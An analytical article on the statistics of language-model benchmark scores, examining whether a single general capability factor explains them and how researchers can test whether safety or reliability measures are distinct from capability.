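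The Open LLM Leaderboard's six scores had an effective dimensionality of 1.66 across all 4,576 models, and between 1.49 and 2.20 in seven subgroups, such as Qwen models or models of similar size. Two of the six benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, a test of instruction following, changed it by 0.30, the largest change for any benchmark.

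### From weak models to strong ones

Sha and Zhao also sorted the leaderboard's models by their composite score over the six benchmarks and calculated the effective dimensionality for 500 neighboring models at a time. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. Because the models are sorted by score rather than release date, these results don't show how models changed over time.

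Sha and Zhao suggest that the strongest models are more varied because some developers focus their training on reasoning and others on knowledge or following instructions. Range restriction could produce the same rise in effective dimensionality. The top 500 models are about a ninth of the leaderboard. If ability were normally distributed, its variance among these models would be about 18% of its variance across the leaderboard, and the formula above would put their effective dimensionality at about 4. The observed value is only 2.52, so the rise needs no explanation beyond range restriction.

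The low figure in the upper middle is more surprising, because those 500 models have very similar composite scores. Sha and Zhao conclude that benchmark scores become more positively correlated as models get stronger. But for standardized scores, effective dimensionality depends only on the squares of the correlations, so a strong negative correlation lowers it as much as an equally strong positive one. Among models with nearly equal composite scores, a higher score on one benchmark must come with a lower score on another. The single dominant direction in this group is therefore probably a trade-off between benchmarks rather than general ability.

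Sha and Zhao did have submission dates for SWE-bench Verified. Its effective dimensionality fell by 28% as the average agent's solve rate rose from 25% to 66%. Most of that decline seems to be a ceiling effect, since the trend disappeared on 70 tasks whose variance had hardly changed.

### A correlation that changes sign

In *BenchScope*, the choice of models most clearly affects the correlation between scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories. The correlation is about +0.50 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a subset of 188 for which Sha and Zhao had more detailed results.

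Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size, but their own controls do not support this explanation. Size could explain the reversal if larger models were better at both tests but models of the same size had to trade one off against the other. The two correlations should then be close once size is held constant. Instead, holding size constant lowers the correlation in the full leaderboard to +0.32, using the 3,502 models with known parameter counts, but leaves the correlation in the subset at −0.625.

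The breakdown by size supports the same conclusion. Of the 188 models, 161 have at least 14 billion parameters. The correlation is −0.68 among the 111 with 14 to 35 billion and −0.30 among the 50 larger ones. Yet the correlation is positive in all seven subgroups of the full leaderboard, including some that also contain only models of similar size. Size therefore explains part of the positive correlation on the full leaderboard, but almost none of the negative correlation among the 188 models.

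The more likely cause is how the 188 models were selected. Sha and Zhao describe them as all the models with public results for each subtask, but Kearns recovered subtask results on BIG-Bench Hard for 4,395 models from the same leaderboard. Sha and Zhao also say that the subset has too many well-known models. If models become well known by having high average scores, selection alone could create a negative correlation. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.5 and only the 4% of models with the highest average on the two are kept, the same fraction as 188 out of 4,576. A model with a modest score on one benchmark then qualifies only if it did exceptionally well on the other, and with normally distributed scores the correlation becomes about −0.45. Sha and Zhao do not report enough about the selection to confirm this explanation.

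The sign of the correlation matters when combining benchmarks into one score. Sha and Zhao prove that if two benchmarks correlate at ρ, no weighted average with positive weights can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. This limit is 0.87 at ρ = +0.50 but 0.42 at ρ = −0.64, where any combined ranking would be a poor guide to at least one of the two benchmarks.

### Did the general factor decline?

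Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (April 2026) argues that the general factor grew stronger until early 2024, while every developer was scaling up similar models, and then weakened as developers began to specialize. He bases this on 22 models, divided into four periods, that have complete scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component |
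|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall to 64% is almost no evidence of a decline, because with only four models the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance even if the scores were pure noise. Krakauer acknowledges in an appendix that parallel analysis is impossible with four models and four benchmarks. He also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for this period as a sign of a second factor, but it can be at most 1.44, because the eigenvalues of four standardized benchmarks add up to 4 and the first component accounts for 64% of that total.

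The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, is supported by slightly more data. When Krakauer adds GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the figure drops similarly, from 92% to 77%. He argues that the drop must reflect real differences in how developers built their models, because models released within a few months of each other have had little time to improve together.

However, the second period lasts 13 months and the third only six. Scores in his data rise by 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 points a year on MATH, so the longer period should include a wider range of ability. If the standard deviation of ability in the third period were a little over half that in the second, the shared variance would fall to 30% of its earlier value. By the range restriction formula, this would lower the mean correlation from 0.90 to 0.73, which is the drop he found. The estimates are also very uncertain.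 With seven models, a 95% interval around a single correlation of 0.73 runs from about −0.05 to 0.96.

Krakauer's other main analysis shows no such fall. He added the models one at a time in order of release and repeated the PCA at each step. The first component's share stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. This does not rule out a decline among new models, because the weak early models stay in the table and keep the range wide. A test for a change in the sequence gave p = 0.004, but each step adds only one model to the previous set. Krakauer also warns that the test confounds a trend over time with a change in structure.

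He also reports that the first component of the five-benchmark table rotated by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 entered the sample, and he calls this the "Great Rotation" in what general intelligence means for AI. Dropping DeepSeek V3 from the full sample rotates the component by 5.6 degrees, so the shift mostly reflects that one model. The shift is also small, since the cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994.

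### Removing the trend over time

To remove the part of the correlations that comes from newer models being better at everything, Krakauer fitted a straight line to scores against release date for each of five benchmarks, then ran a PCA on the residuals. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. Across the 19 models with complete scores, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten pairwise correlations stayed positive, and parallel analysis still supported one component.

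The fall to 77% comes from removing the time trend from the same 19 models. It is not a decline over time, although Krakauer's abstract describes the share as "reducing to 77% by 2024". Detrending works like range restriction, because it removes variance that the benchmarks share and leaves the variance specific to each. A 90% first component on five benchmarks implies a mean correlation of about 0.875. If release date explains 60% of the variance in every benchmark, the residuals should correlate at (0.875 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.69, and Krakauer found 0.71. The first component therefore shrank by about as much as expected from removing a common trend. Krakauer interprets the mostly negative correlations that remain after removing the first component as further signs of specialization. In his detrended data, however, models of the same age still differ mainly along one dimension.

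Data from 2026 also show a strong general factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The snapshot included complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance. Parallel analysis kept only that component because the second eigenvalue, 0.91, was below the threshold of 1.57. The benchmarks differ from Krakauer's, so the shares of variance are not directly comparable, but a correlation of 0.79 is far above the 0.43 in his last period.

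Zhu also ran a three-factor analysis. Adjusting it for release date lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points (95% interval −5.3 to 32.7). This share is unstable. It rose from 74.5% to 90.2% when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, which reduced the sample only from 96 rows to 89. A plausible explanation is that the three factors overlap so much that small changes in the data alter how the analysis divides the variance among them. Seven near-duplicates are unlikely to have hidden that much of a general factor.

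### All public models or the current leaders

The Open LLM Leaderboard is close to a census of models with downloadable weights, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, but it has no proprietary models and nothing newer than March 2025. Samples of leading models include the proprietary systems that most people use, but they are small and depend on which models companies release and evaluators choose to test. Zhu calls the Artificial Analysis data a convenience sample and limits the conclusions to models on that leaderboard.

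One advantage of leading models is that evaluators test them more thoroughly. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu estimated the capability of hundreds of models and found a median standard error of 0.187 for the weakest fifth and 0.084 for the strongest. The extra data help separate models of similar ability, because noise would otherwise account for more of the differences between them.

A broad sample of models is better for building a general capability scale or fitting an observational scaling law, because both need models that differ widely. It can also show how benchmark scores change with model size, a figure that developers of leading models rarely publish. Analysts should count model families as well as models, and test predictions on families left out of the fitting.

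For a company choosing between current models, a sample of those models is more relevant than the whole leaderboard, and differences that are small across the leaderboard may matter. In Zhu's data, the average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in four tests of professional and agentic work, while three factors explained 81%, even though parallel analysis supported only one factor. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, so the gain is modest evidence for extra dimensions.

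The choice of models also affects whether a reliability or safety measure appears separate from capability. Such a measure will usually correlate less with capability among a few leading models than across a broad sample, even if the underlying relationship is the same. Researchers can guard against this by reporting how widely capability scores vary in each sample and by comparing regression slopes and prediction errors in score points. If the relationship is linear, selecting models by capability changes the correlation but not the slope or the typical error. Small panels can also produce correlations that do not last. For example, a correlation between capability and safety in AI agents vanished when the panel grew from 7 models to 18.

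## What produces the dominant first component?

Almost every table of capability benchmarks has a large first component, though its size depends on which models are included and how the analyst processes their scores. The component follows from the correlations between benchmarks. If every benchmark correlates positively with every other, the first component must give all of them positive weights. The essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) illustrates this by simulating a thousand tables of random positive correlations between five imaginary tests. A single factor explained 47% of the variance on average, although no underlying ability produced the correlations. An explanation of the dominant component therefore has to show why real benchmarks correlate so strongly across models, often at 0.7 or 0.8.

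There are at least six possible reasons. The table shows what each one predicts if it is the only reason.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Raising the ability improves every benchmark, including unusual ones |
| Training scale | Models with equal compute have no common factor |
| General progress over time | Models released at the same time have no common factor |
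| Shared training data | Benchmarks far from the usual training text correlate weakly with the rest |
| Overlap between the skills that tests need | Improving one skill helps only the benchmarks that use it |
| Developers working on every benchmark at once | Benchmarks that developers ignore fall behind |

Several of these explanations can be true together. For example, more training compute might strengthen one general ability or thousands of separate skills, and the scores could look the same either way.

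### Thomson's dice

Spearman believed that a regular pattern in a correlation table indicated a general factor. In this pattern, with the tests in the right order, the correlations fall steadily from left to right and top to bottom, and the entries in any two columns keep a constant ratio. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced nearly the same pattern with dice.

Each die stood for a small element of ability, and a boy's score on a test was the total of the dice assigned to it. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted toward only one of the ten tests and the other 36 counted toward two to five each, so none came close to being general. The correlation between two tests is the number of dice they share, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers of dice in each test. For example, two tests with 20 and 21 dice that share five correlate at 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.24.

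Thomson and his students threw the whole set of dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. Spearman's criterion should equal 1 when a general factor is present, and it averaged 1.04 for these throws. The expected correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a table with a real general factor, so an experimenter would need over a thousand boys to tell the two apart. Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, since his experiment showed only that Spearman's evidence could not settle whether it exists.

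He had arranged these overlaps by hand, but in his later versions each test draws its elements at random. Tredoux (2025) derives an expected correlation of √(p₁p₂) between two tests that use fractions p₁ and p₂ of all the elements. Tests that use 64% and 49% of the elements would then correlate at 0.56. A one-factor model with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 gives the same correlation, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) describes the two models as statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

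Tredoux objects that elements which can contribute to any test are just general ability cut into pieces. Mathematically, he is partly right, because a person's total over all the elements correlates with each test at √p, which equals the test's loading in the one-factor model. But the two accounts still have different implications for training. Improving one element out of thousands helps a little on the tests that use it, whereas improving a single general ability helps on every test.

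Overlap between independent skills is probably not enough to produce the dominant first component in language models. Suppose a benchmark needs 1,000 skills, each model has an even chance of having each one, and a model's score is the share of skills it has. Scores would then have a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. The base models that Ruan and colleagues studied have a standard deviation of about 18 points on MMLU, which is what about eight independent skills would produce. Small differences in skill can produce larger differences in scores if each question needs several skills at once. Still, the wide spread suggests that models gain many skills together, which overlap does not explain.

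*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests a test that uses more than correlations. If there are fewer factors than benchmarks, the models' noise-free scores must lie in a flat space with only as many dimensions as factors. Thomson's elements impose no such limit. Evaluators could try this test on AI models, since they can add questions until the noise is small. The result might still be ambiguous, because one general ability plus a specific ability for each benchmark would also spread the noise-free scores in every direction.

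### Scale, time and shared data

Training scale and release date explain part of the correlation, but not all of it. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on their general factor, with diminishing returns. A strong common factor remained when Kearns controlled for parameter count and when Krakauer removed the trend over time. Parameter count and release date are rough measures of scale, so scale could still explain some of what remains. But model families such as BLOOM and Phi-2 also differ greatly in how well they perform for the same compute, and differences in efficiency that extend across many benchmarks would also create a common factor.

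Shared training data is harder to assess. Krakauer suggests that overlapping web text could produce positive correlations without any shared mechanism, but text that every model has seen cannot explain differences between models. The data matter only if models differ in the amount or quality of their training text and those differences affect many benchmarks at once. Better filtering of web pages might have such a broad effect. Researchers could test this by training models with equal compute on different collections of text and seeing which benchmark scores rise together.

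Krakauer also tried to separate a real mechanism from a statistical by-product. Within each of two periods, he removed the first component and checked which benchmarks still correlated. Four of the six pairs of benchmarks had negative correlations in both periods, which he interprets as a genuine trade-off between abilities. But removing a first component makes the remaining correlations negative by arithmetic. If k benchmarks all correlate equally, every remaining correlation is −1/(k − 1), or −0.33 for four benchmarks. One should therefore expect negative correlations in both periods whatever produced the first component. The two periods also contained only eight and seven models.

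### Epoch AI's "Claudiness"

If developers choose what to work on, their choices should show in the scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what varies besides general capability in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. For this analysis, Epoch AI kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, using the highest score when a model had results at several reasoning settings. It then converted the scores to logits, filled in each missing score from the five most similar models, and ran a PCA.

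The first component explained about half of the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks. The twelve largest weights ranged from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. The share of variance explained was lower than the 70% to 90% in many other tables, probably because these benchmarks are more varied and include video, computer use and a factory-building game.

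The second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and the later ones looked like noise. Tests of agents doing office work, operating a computer and playing the factory game had weights of 0.33 to 0.42 on the second component, while two visual tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems had weights of −0.26 to −0.35. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

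The five models lowest on the component all came from OpenAI, so it could equally be a contrast between two companies. It does not seem to be a by-product of differences in benchmark difficulty, since GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini are both at the low end. BenchPress's second factor, which separates coding from competition mathematics, is similar in some ways.

The way missing scores were filled in may have strengthened the component. If the models most similar to a Claude model are mostly other Claude models, its missing scores will be averages of theirs, and the family will look more uniform than it is. A parallel analysis on random tables without gaps would not account for this effect, which matters because the component is already borderline.

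### A deep or a contingent dimension

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that could produce a dominant first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which improves it at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each needs its own work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of the abilities.

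AI has resembled both worlds at different times. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, while early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and overtook specialized systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI argues that developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is also evidence for the contingent world, but a company might buy such data even if the training transfers well to other tasks.

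The distinction matters for forecasts because models in a contingent world can keep improving broadly only while companies can afford to pay for each improvement. In a deep world, progress on the tasks developers care about also improves performance on other tasks, without separate spending on them.

Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data and checking whether the scores correlate with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what was in the training data. Evaluators also tend to notice benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so the known benchmarks are a biased sample. A positive correlation would not be conclusive, because even an unusual test needs familiar skills, such as understanding instructions, and scores could therefore correlate with general capability in a contingent world too. A low correlation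 on a long test with little noise would be more informative.

Another test would be to keep a benchmark secret for a year, then publish it and wait for developers to work on it. In a deep world, the benchmark's relationship to the capability score should stay the same after publication, while in a contingent world new models should start to score higher on it than their general capability predicts. The evaluator would need a second set of similar questions, kept secret throughout, to rule out memorized answers.

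The most direct evidence would come from training models on one skill and measuring the effect on the others. Two studies of smaller models come close to doing this.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, asked how much of the disagreement between benchmarks arises because some models have had more practice on them. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who fitted curves to pretraining compute.) They first tested 61 models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks in subjects such as grammar, common sense, medicine and mathematics. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and tested each copy on held-out questions from the same benchmark.

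| Measure | As released | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement between benchmarks (Kendall's tau) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| First component, all 61 models | 70% | 86% |
| Second component, all 61 models | 13% | 7% |
| First component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A Kendall's tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank about 76% of model pairs in the same order, and 0.76 means that they agree on 88%, so equal preparation halved the disagreements. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, was the biggest outlier and improved the most. Its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 before fine-tuning to 0.74 after.

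Zhang and colleagues conclude that the score matrix becomes "essentially rank one", meaning that one number per model is enough. This is a reasonable description of the Qwen models but a weaker one of the full set, where the first component leaves out 14% of the variance, as much as three average benchmarks contain. Their result does suggest that about half of the variation outside the first component came from unequal preparation. In an ordinary table of scores, a second component that looks like a separate ability may partly reflect which developers trained on material resembling which tests.

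Better measurement could also explain some of the change. Before fine-tuning, the smallest models may have been guessing on many of the tests or failing to use the expected format, and their scores would then have ranked them partly at random. The choice of benchmarks may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues dropped six because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models, and fine-tuning might have done less to bring model rankings on those six into line with the others.

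However, fine-tuning does not seem to have created the common ranking. For models without instruction tuning, Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts text, on documents written after the models' release. They compared perplexity rankings before fine-tuning with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning and found an average tau of 0.78. Models' scores on the first component also rose with pretraining compute. Models therefore differ along one main dimension in how well they can learn these tasks, and pretraining largely determines where they fall on it.

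This fits a deep world, but it also fits one where more compute builds many skills at once. The experiment imitates developers who prepare their models for every benchmark. Equal preparation raised the first component's share of variance from 70% to 86% without making any model's abilities more general. If developers of leading models increasingly train for the same tasks, the first component could grow for the same reason. None of this has been tested directly on leading models, because the largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and some companies do not easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models.

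### Causes among models with the same base

Jin and colleagues controlled for differences in pretraining by comparing models built on the same base model. They treat the base model as a common cause of all a model's abilities, and fine-tuning as an intervention on some of them. Their method assumes that a few hidden factors determine benchmark scores through the same linear formula for every base model. It also assumes that the factors influence one another without loops, and that each has its own independent source of variation. The direction of each influence is the same for every base model, though its strength can vary.

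Correlations alone cannot show which of two abilities influences the other. Jin and colleagues therefore applied independent component analysis to the models derived from each base model. This method looks for independent sources with non-normal distributions. They then searched for the ordering of factors and the single set of links between factors and benchmarks that best fitted several base models at once.

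An analysis of the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard found a chain of three factors. A general ability, close to the BIG-Bench Hard score, influences instruction following, which in turn influences advanced mathematics. The model fitted well for four base models, two Llama and two Qwen, scoring 0.04 on a measure of how far the sources depart from independence, where 0 is perfect. The analysis left out the descendants of a fifth base model, Qwen2-7B, because the fit was better without them. The factors' links to benchmarks did not hold well for some other base models.

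They also fine-tuned models directly on IFEval, the test of instruction following. If instruction following improves mathematics, MATH scores should rise as well.

| Base model | IFEval | MATH | Largest change on the other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% | +3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% | 1 point |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% | −4 points |
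| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% | −3 points |

Jin and colleagues interpret these results as supporting the link to mathematics. The two Qwen models improved by a few points on MATH, but Llama-3-8B gained nothing when its IFEval score rose by 38 points. The official instruction-tuned versions show larger gains in mathematics, but their developers may have trained them on mathematics too. The same problem affects the whole causal chain. A team that uses better data may improve both instruction following and mathematics, and the method could mistake this common cause for an effect of one ability on the other.

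The experiment provides more evidence about the deep and contingent worlds. Training on IFEval raised its score by 17 to 47 points and barely changed most other benchmark scores, which should not happen if developers can only raise a single ability. However, the models may have learned to follow IFEval's particular kinds of instruction rather than gained a broad skill.

General ability was much harder to change by fine-tuning. Pretraining compute explained 57% of the variance in BIG-Bench Hard scores. At equal compute, fine-tuned models scored about 1.7 points lower than models that were only pretrained. Some abilities therefore seem to come mostly from pretraining and rise together, while others depend on what a developer does after pretraining.

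### How well the evidence supports each explanation

Training scale is the best-supported explanation, because compute predicts the first component within model families and after equal fine-tuning. It is not the whole explanation, since the capability gained from a given amount of compute varies widely between families. Progress over time also contributes, but only because newer models have more compute, better data and better methods. Even models of the same age differ mostly along one dimension.

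The evidence that developers work on everything at once is indirect. Equal preparation strengthens the first component, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models differ in ways that fit the companies' priorities. But no study has measured how much effort developers put into each benchmark and compared it with the scores. This explanation for the first component is most plausible for leading models, which receive extensive specialized training. It is least plausible for base models from before 2024, which show a strong first component without such training.

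Overlap between skills must explain some of the correlation between similar benchmarks, but it can't explain the large differences between models without scale or another common cause. The role of shared training data remains mostly untested. The IFEval experiment conflicts with the strict version of the hypothesis that models have a single underlying ability. Most of the evidence fits a looser version, in which pretraining produces a broad ability and later training adds narrower ones, but it also fits a large collection of skills that all improve with compute.

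These explanations lead to different predictions about properties that developers have not worked on. If the first component comes mainly from pretraining, such a property could still improve with scale. If it comes mainly from developers' efforts, the property may not improve even as every familiar benchmark score rises.

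## How can a reliability measure be shown to be independent of capability?

To find out whether reliability rises with general capability, researchers have to measure the two separately and compare them. They can't instead run a PCA on a table of benchmark scores, take the first component as capability and look for reliability among the later ones, because PCA fixes some properties of the later components in advance.

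PCA makes models' scores on every later component uncorrelated with their scores on the first, whatever the data. If an analyst treats the first component as capability and names the second "reliability", the lack of correlation between them is therefore not evidence that reliability is independent of capability. If real reliability correlates with capability at 0.5, no later component can match it, because part of it lies along the first.

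The later components also miss anything the benchmarks do not record. If the columns hold only average accuracy, for example, PCA cannot distinguish an agent that always solves the same tasks from an equally accurate one that succeeds at random.

### Why removing the first component creates apparent trade-offs

Some analysts subtract the first component and study the remaining correlations. The subtraction itself usually makes most of these correlations negative, even when the original correlations are not all equal.

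Suppose k standardized benchmarks have equal loadings on the first component. The component is then proportional to a model's average score, so removing it means subtracting that average from each of the model's scores. Call the residuals e₁ to e_k. They add up to zero for every model, so their sum has no variance:

0 = Var(e₁ + … + e_k) = kv + k(k − 1)c

Here v is the variance of each residual (equal loadings make these variances equal) and c is the average covariance between two residuals. Solving for c gives −v/(k − 1), and dividing by v turns this into a mean correlation of

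−1/(k − 1).

That is −0.25 for five benchmarks and −0.09 for twelve, whatever the original correlations were.

Krakauer removed the first component from his table of 19 models and five benchmarks. Its loadings were nearly equal (0.44 to 0.46, where exact equality would be 0.447), so the formula predicts a mean correlation of about −0.25 between the benchmarks' residuals. He found −0.24, with seven of the ten pairs negative, and concluded that general intelligence in AI models suppresses specialized abilities. But five benchmarks that measured a single ability plus random noise would give the same average.

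The formula fixes only the average, so the pattern of individual pairs can still be informative. Among Krakauer's residuals, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at +0.59 and GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at −0.80. The same grouping appears when he instead removes the trend over time, a method that does not force any correlation to be negative. The first two pairs then correlate at 0.86 and 0.90, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at only 0.47. The grouping could reflect a difference between reasoning and routine execution, as Krakauer suggests, but it could also reflect difficulty, since MATH and GPQA Diamond are the harder tests.

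Neuroscientists have argued over the same arithmetic. Many of them subtract the whole brain's average signal from the signal at each location, and a widely cited 2005 study that did so found two brain networks whose activity moved in opposite directions. Murphy and Fox, who had earlier taken opposite sides in the dispute, agree in *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* (2017) that the subtraction forces correlations to average about zero, so some must be negative. They also agree that it does not determine where in the brain the negative correlations appear or whether they recur across people. The equivalent check for benchmarks is whether the same pairs separate in a new set of models.

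The subtraction can also make a measure appear to vary when it does not. Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, invented scores for ten students on four attributes, giving every student the same score on one of them. He then shifted each student's scores so that they added up to 100. The constant attribute then had the widest spread of the four, because its shifted score depended only on the student's other scores, being higher when those were lower. If every model did equally well on a safety test, subtracting each model's average in this way would make the strongest models look the least safe.

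### Ren and colleagues' procedure

Ren and colleagues avoid these problems by keeping safety measures out of the PCA. They take the capability score from the first principal component of 12 standardized benchmarks: LogiQA, PIQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande, COPA, MedQA, ARC-Challenge, MMLU, MATH, LAMBADA, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. For example, Llama-3 70B Instruct scores 4.58 and Llama-2 7B Chat scores −1.86.

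Next they score the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score is safer. For attacks on a model's safeguards, the score is the share of attacks that fail. The capabilities correlation is the rank correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores across the 26 chat models.

Ren and colleagues interpret a safety benchmark's correlation with capability by comparing it with correlations between tests of similar things. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82, and the 12 capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average. A safety benchmark whose correlation with capability falls in that range is no more distinct from capability than another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.40 low.

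The 0.40 threshold is a convention that sets only an upper limit, so Ren and colleagues also describe a correlation of −0.50 as low. That label makes sense if the worry is safetywashing, since a developer cannot raise such a score just by training a bigger model. But a measure that falls steadily as capability rises is not independent of it. To show independence, a study needs to find a correlation near zero and estimate it precisely enough to rule out sizeable positive or negative values.

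A rank correlation also ignores the size of the effect. If safety scores rose with each increase in capability, but only from 90.1% for the weakest model to 90.9% for the strongest, the capabilities correlation would be 1 even though capability made almost no practical difference. Ren and colleagues therefore look at the slope as well. Random scores would also have a low correlation with capability, so, as they point out, a low correlation does not show that a safety benchmark is any good.

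### Noise can hide a strong relationship

Measurement noise pulls a correlation toward zero, as Spearman found with his two shooters. If s₁ and s₂ are the shares of each measure's variance that are free of noise, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(s₁s₂).

Suppose a safety property's true correlation with capability is 0.8. The capability score combines many benchmarks, so 90% of its variance is free of noise, compared with only 25% for the safety test. The observed correlation would then be 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.25) = 0.38, just below Ren and colleagues' threshold, so a property that depends heavily on capability would appear to be separate from it.

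The noise-free share of the variance in test scores can easily be as low as 25%. If models refuse about 80% of harmful requests, each model's score on a 100-request test has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the models' true refusal rates have a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, about three quarters of the variance in their scores is noise. Raising the noise-free share to 90% would take about 2,700 requests.

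Analysts can estimate this share by splitting the questions into two halves and correlating models' scores on them. A correlation of r between the halves implies a noise-free share of 2r/(1 + r) for the full test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied this check in an audit of four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. Most of the measures had shares of at least 0.96. The exception was a test of whether models would blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. Its two halves correlated at 0.54, which implies a share of 0.70.

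Splitting the questions does not capture every kind of noise. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, so they could not measure how much a model's score would change in a second run. Prompt format also affects scores. Li and Ni (2026) found in *Measured or Real?* that Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points on a science test with no worked examples in the prompt, but led by 16.6 points with two.

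Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by √(s₁s₂) to recover the true one. Spangher and colleagues note that it is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations. It can fail badly when the noise-free shares, s₁ and s₂, are small. Li and Ni tried it on two measures of how hard images are for a neural network to learn. Some of the estimated shares were close to zero, so in 70 of 100 image categories the correction gave an impossible correlation, above 1 or below −1. They recommend correcting only when both shares are clearly above zero, and then using the upper ends of their confidence intervals as s₁ and s₂. For a very noisy reliability measure, adding questions or repeated runs is safer than any correction.

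The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If an analyst calculates accuracy and consistency from the same runs, a lucky run can affect both. Li and Ni found that errors in their two measures correlated at 0.28 when both came from the same training run, so they compared measures from separate runs.

### A measured zero from 26 models

Even without noise in the tests, a small number of models leaves a wide margin of error in the correlation. The usual approximation for a 95% interval converts the correlation r to ½ log[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts the two endpoints back to correlations. With 26 models, the interval runs from −0.39 to +0.39 for a measured correlation of zero, and from just above zero to 0.68 for a measured correlation of 0.40. The data can therefore hardly distinguish measures above Ren and colleagues'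 threshold from those below it.

Narrowing the interval around zero to ±0.2 takes about 97 models, and narrowing it to ±0.1 takes about 385. These figures assume the models are independent, so a sample with many closely related models would need to be larger.

Wang and colleagues found that correlations from a small sample of models can be misleading. Across seven models, two of their safety benchmarks correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognizing harmless behavior and avoiding harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The 18-model correlation is also unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 when each developer's models are left out in turn.

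### Measures with accuracy built in

Some reliability measures correlate with capability because their formulas include accuracy. One example is the Brier score, which researchers use to judge whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The score is the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better.

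Imagine one model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, and another that is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. The first model's Brier score is

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24,

and the same calculation gives 0.09 for the second. The more accurate model looks much better calibrated, although neither has any calibration error.

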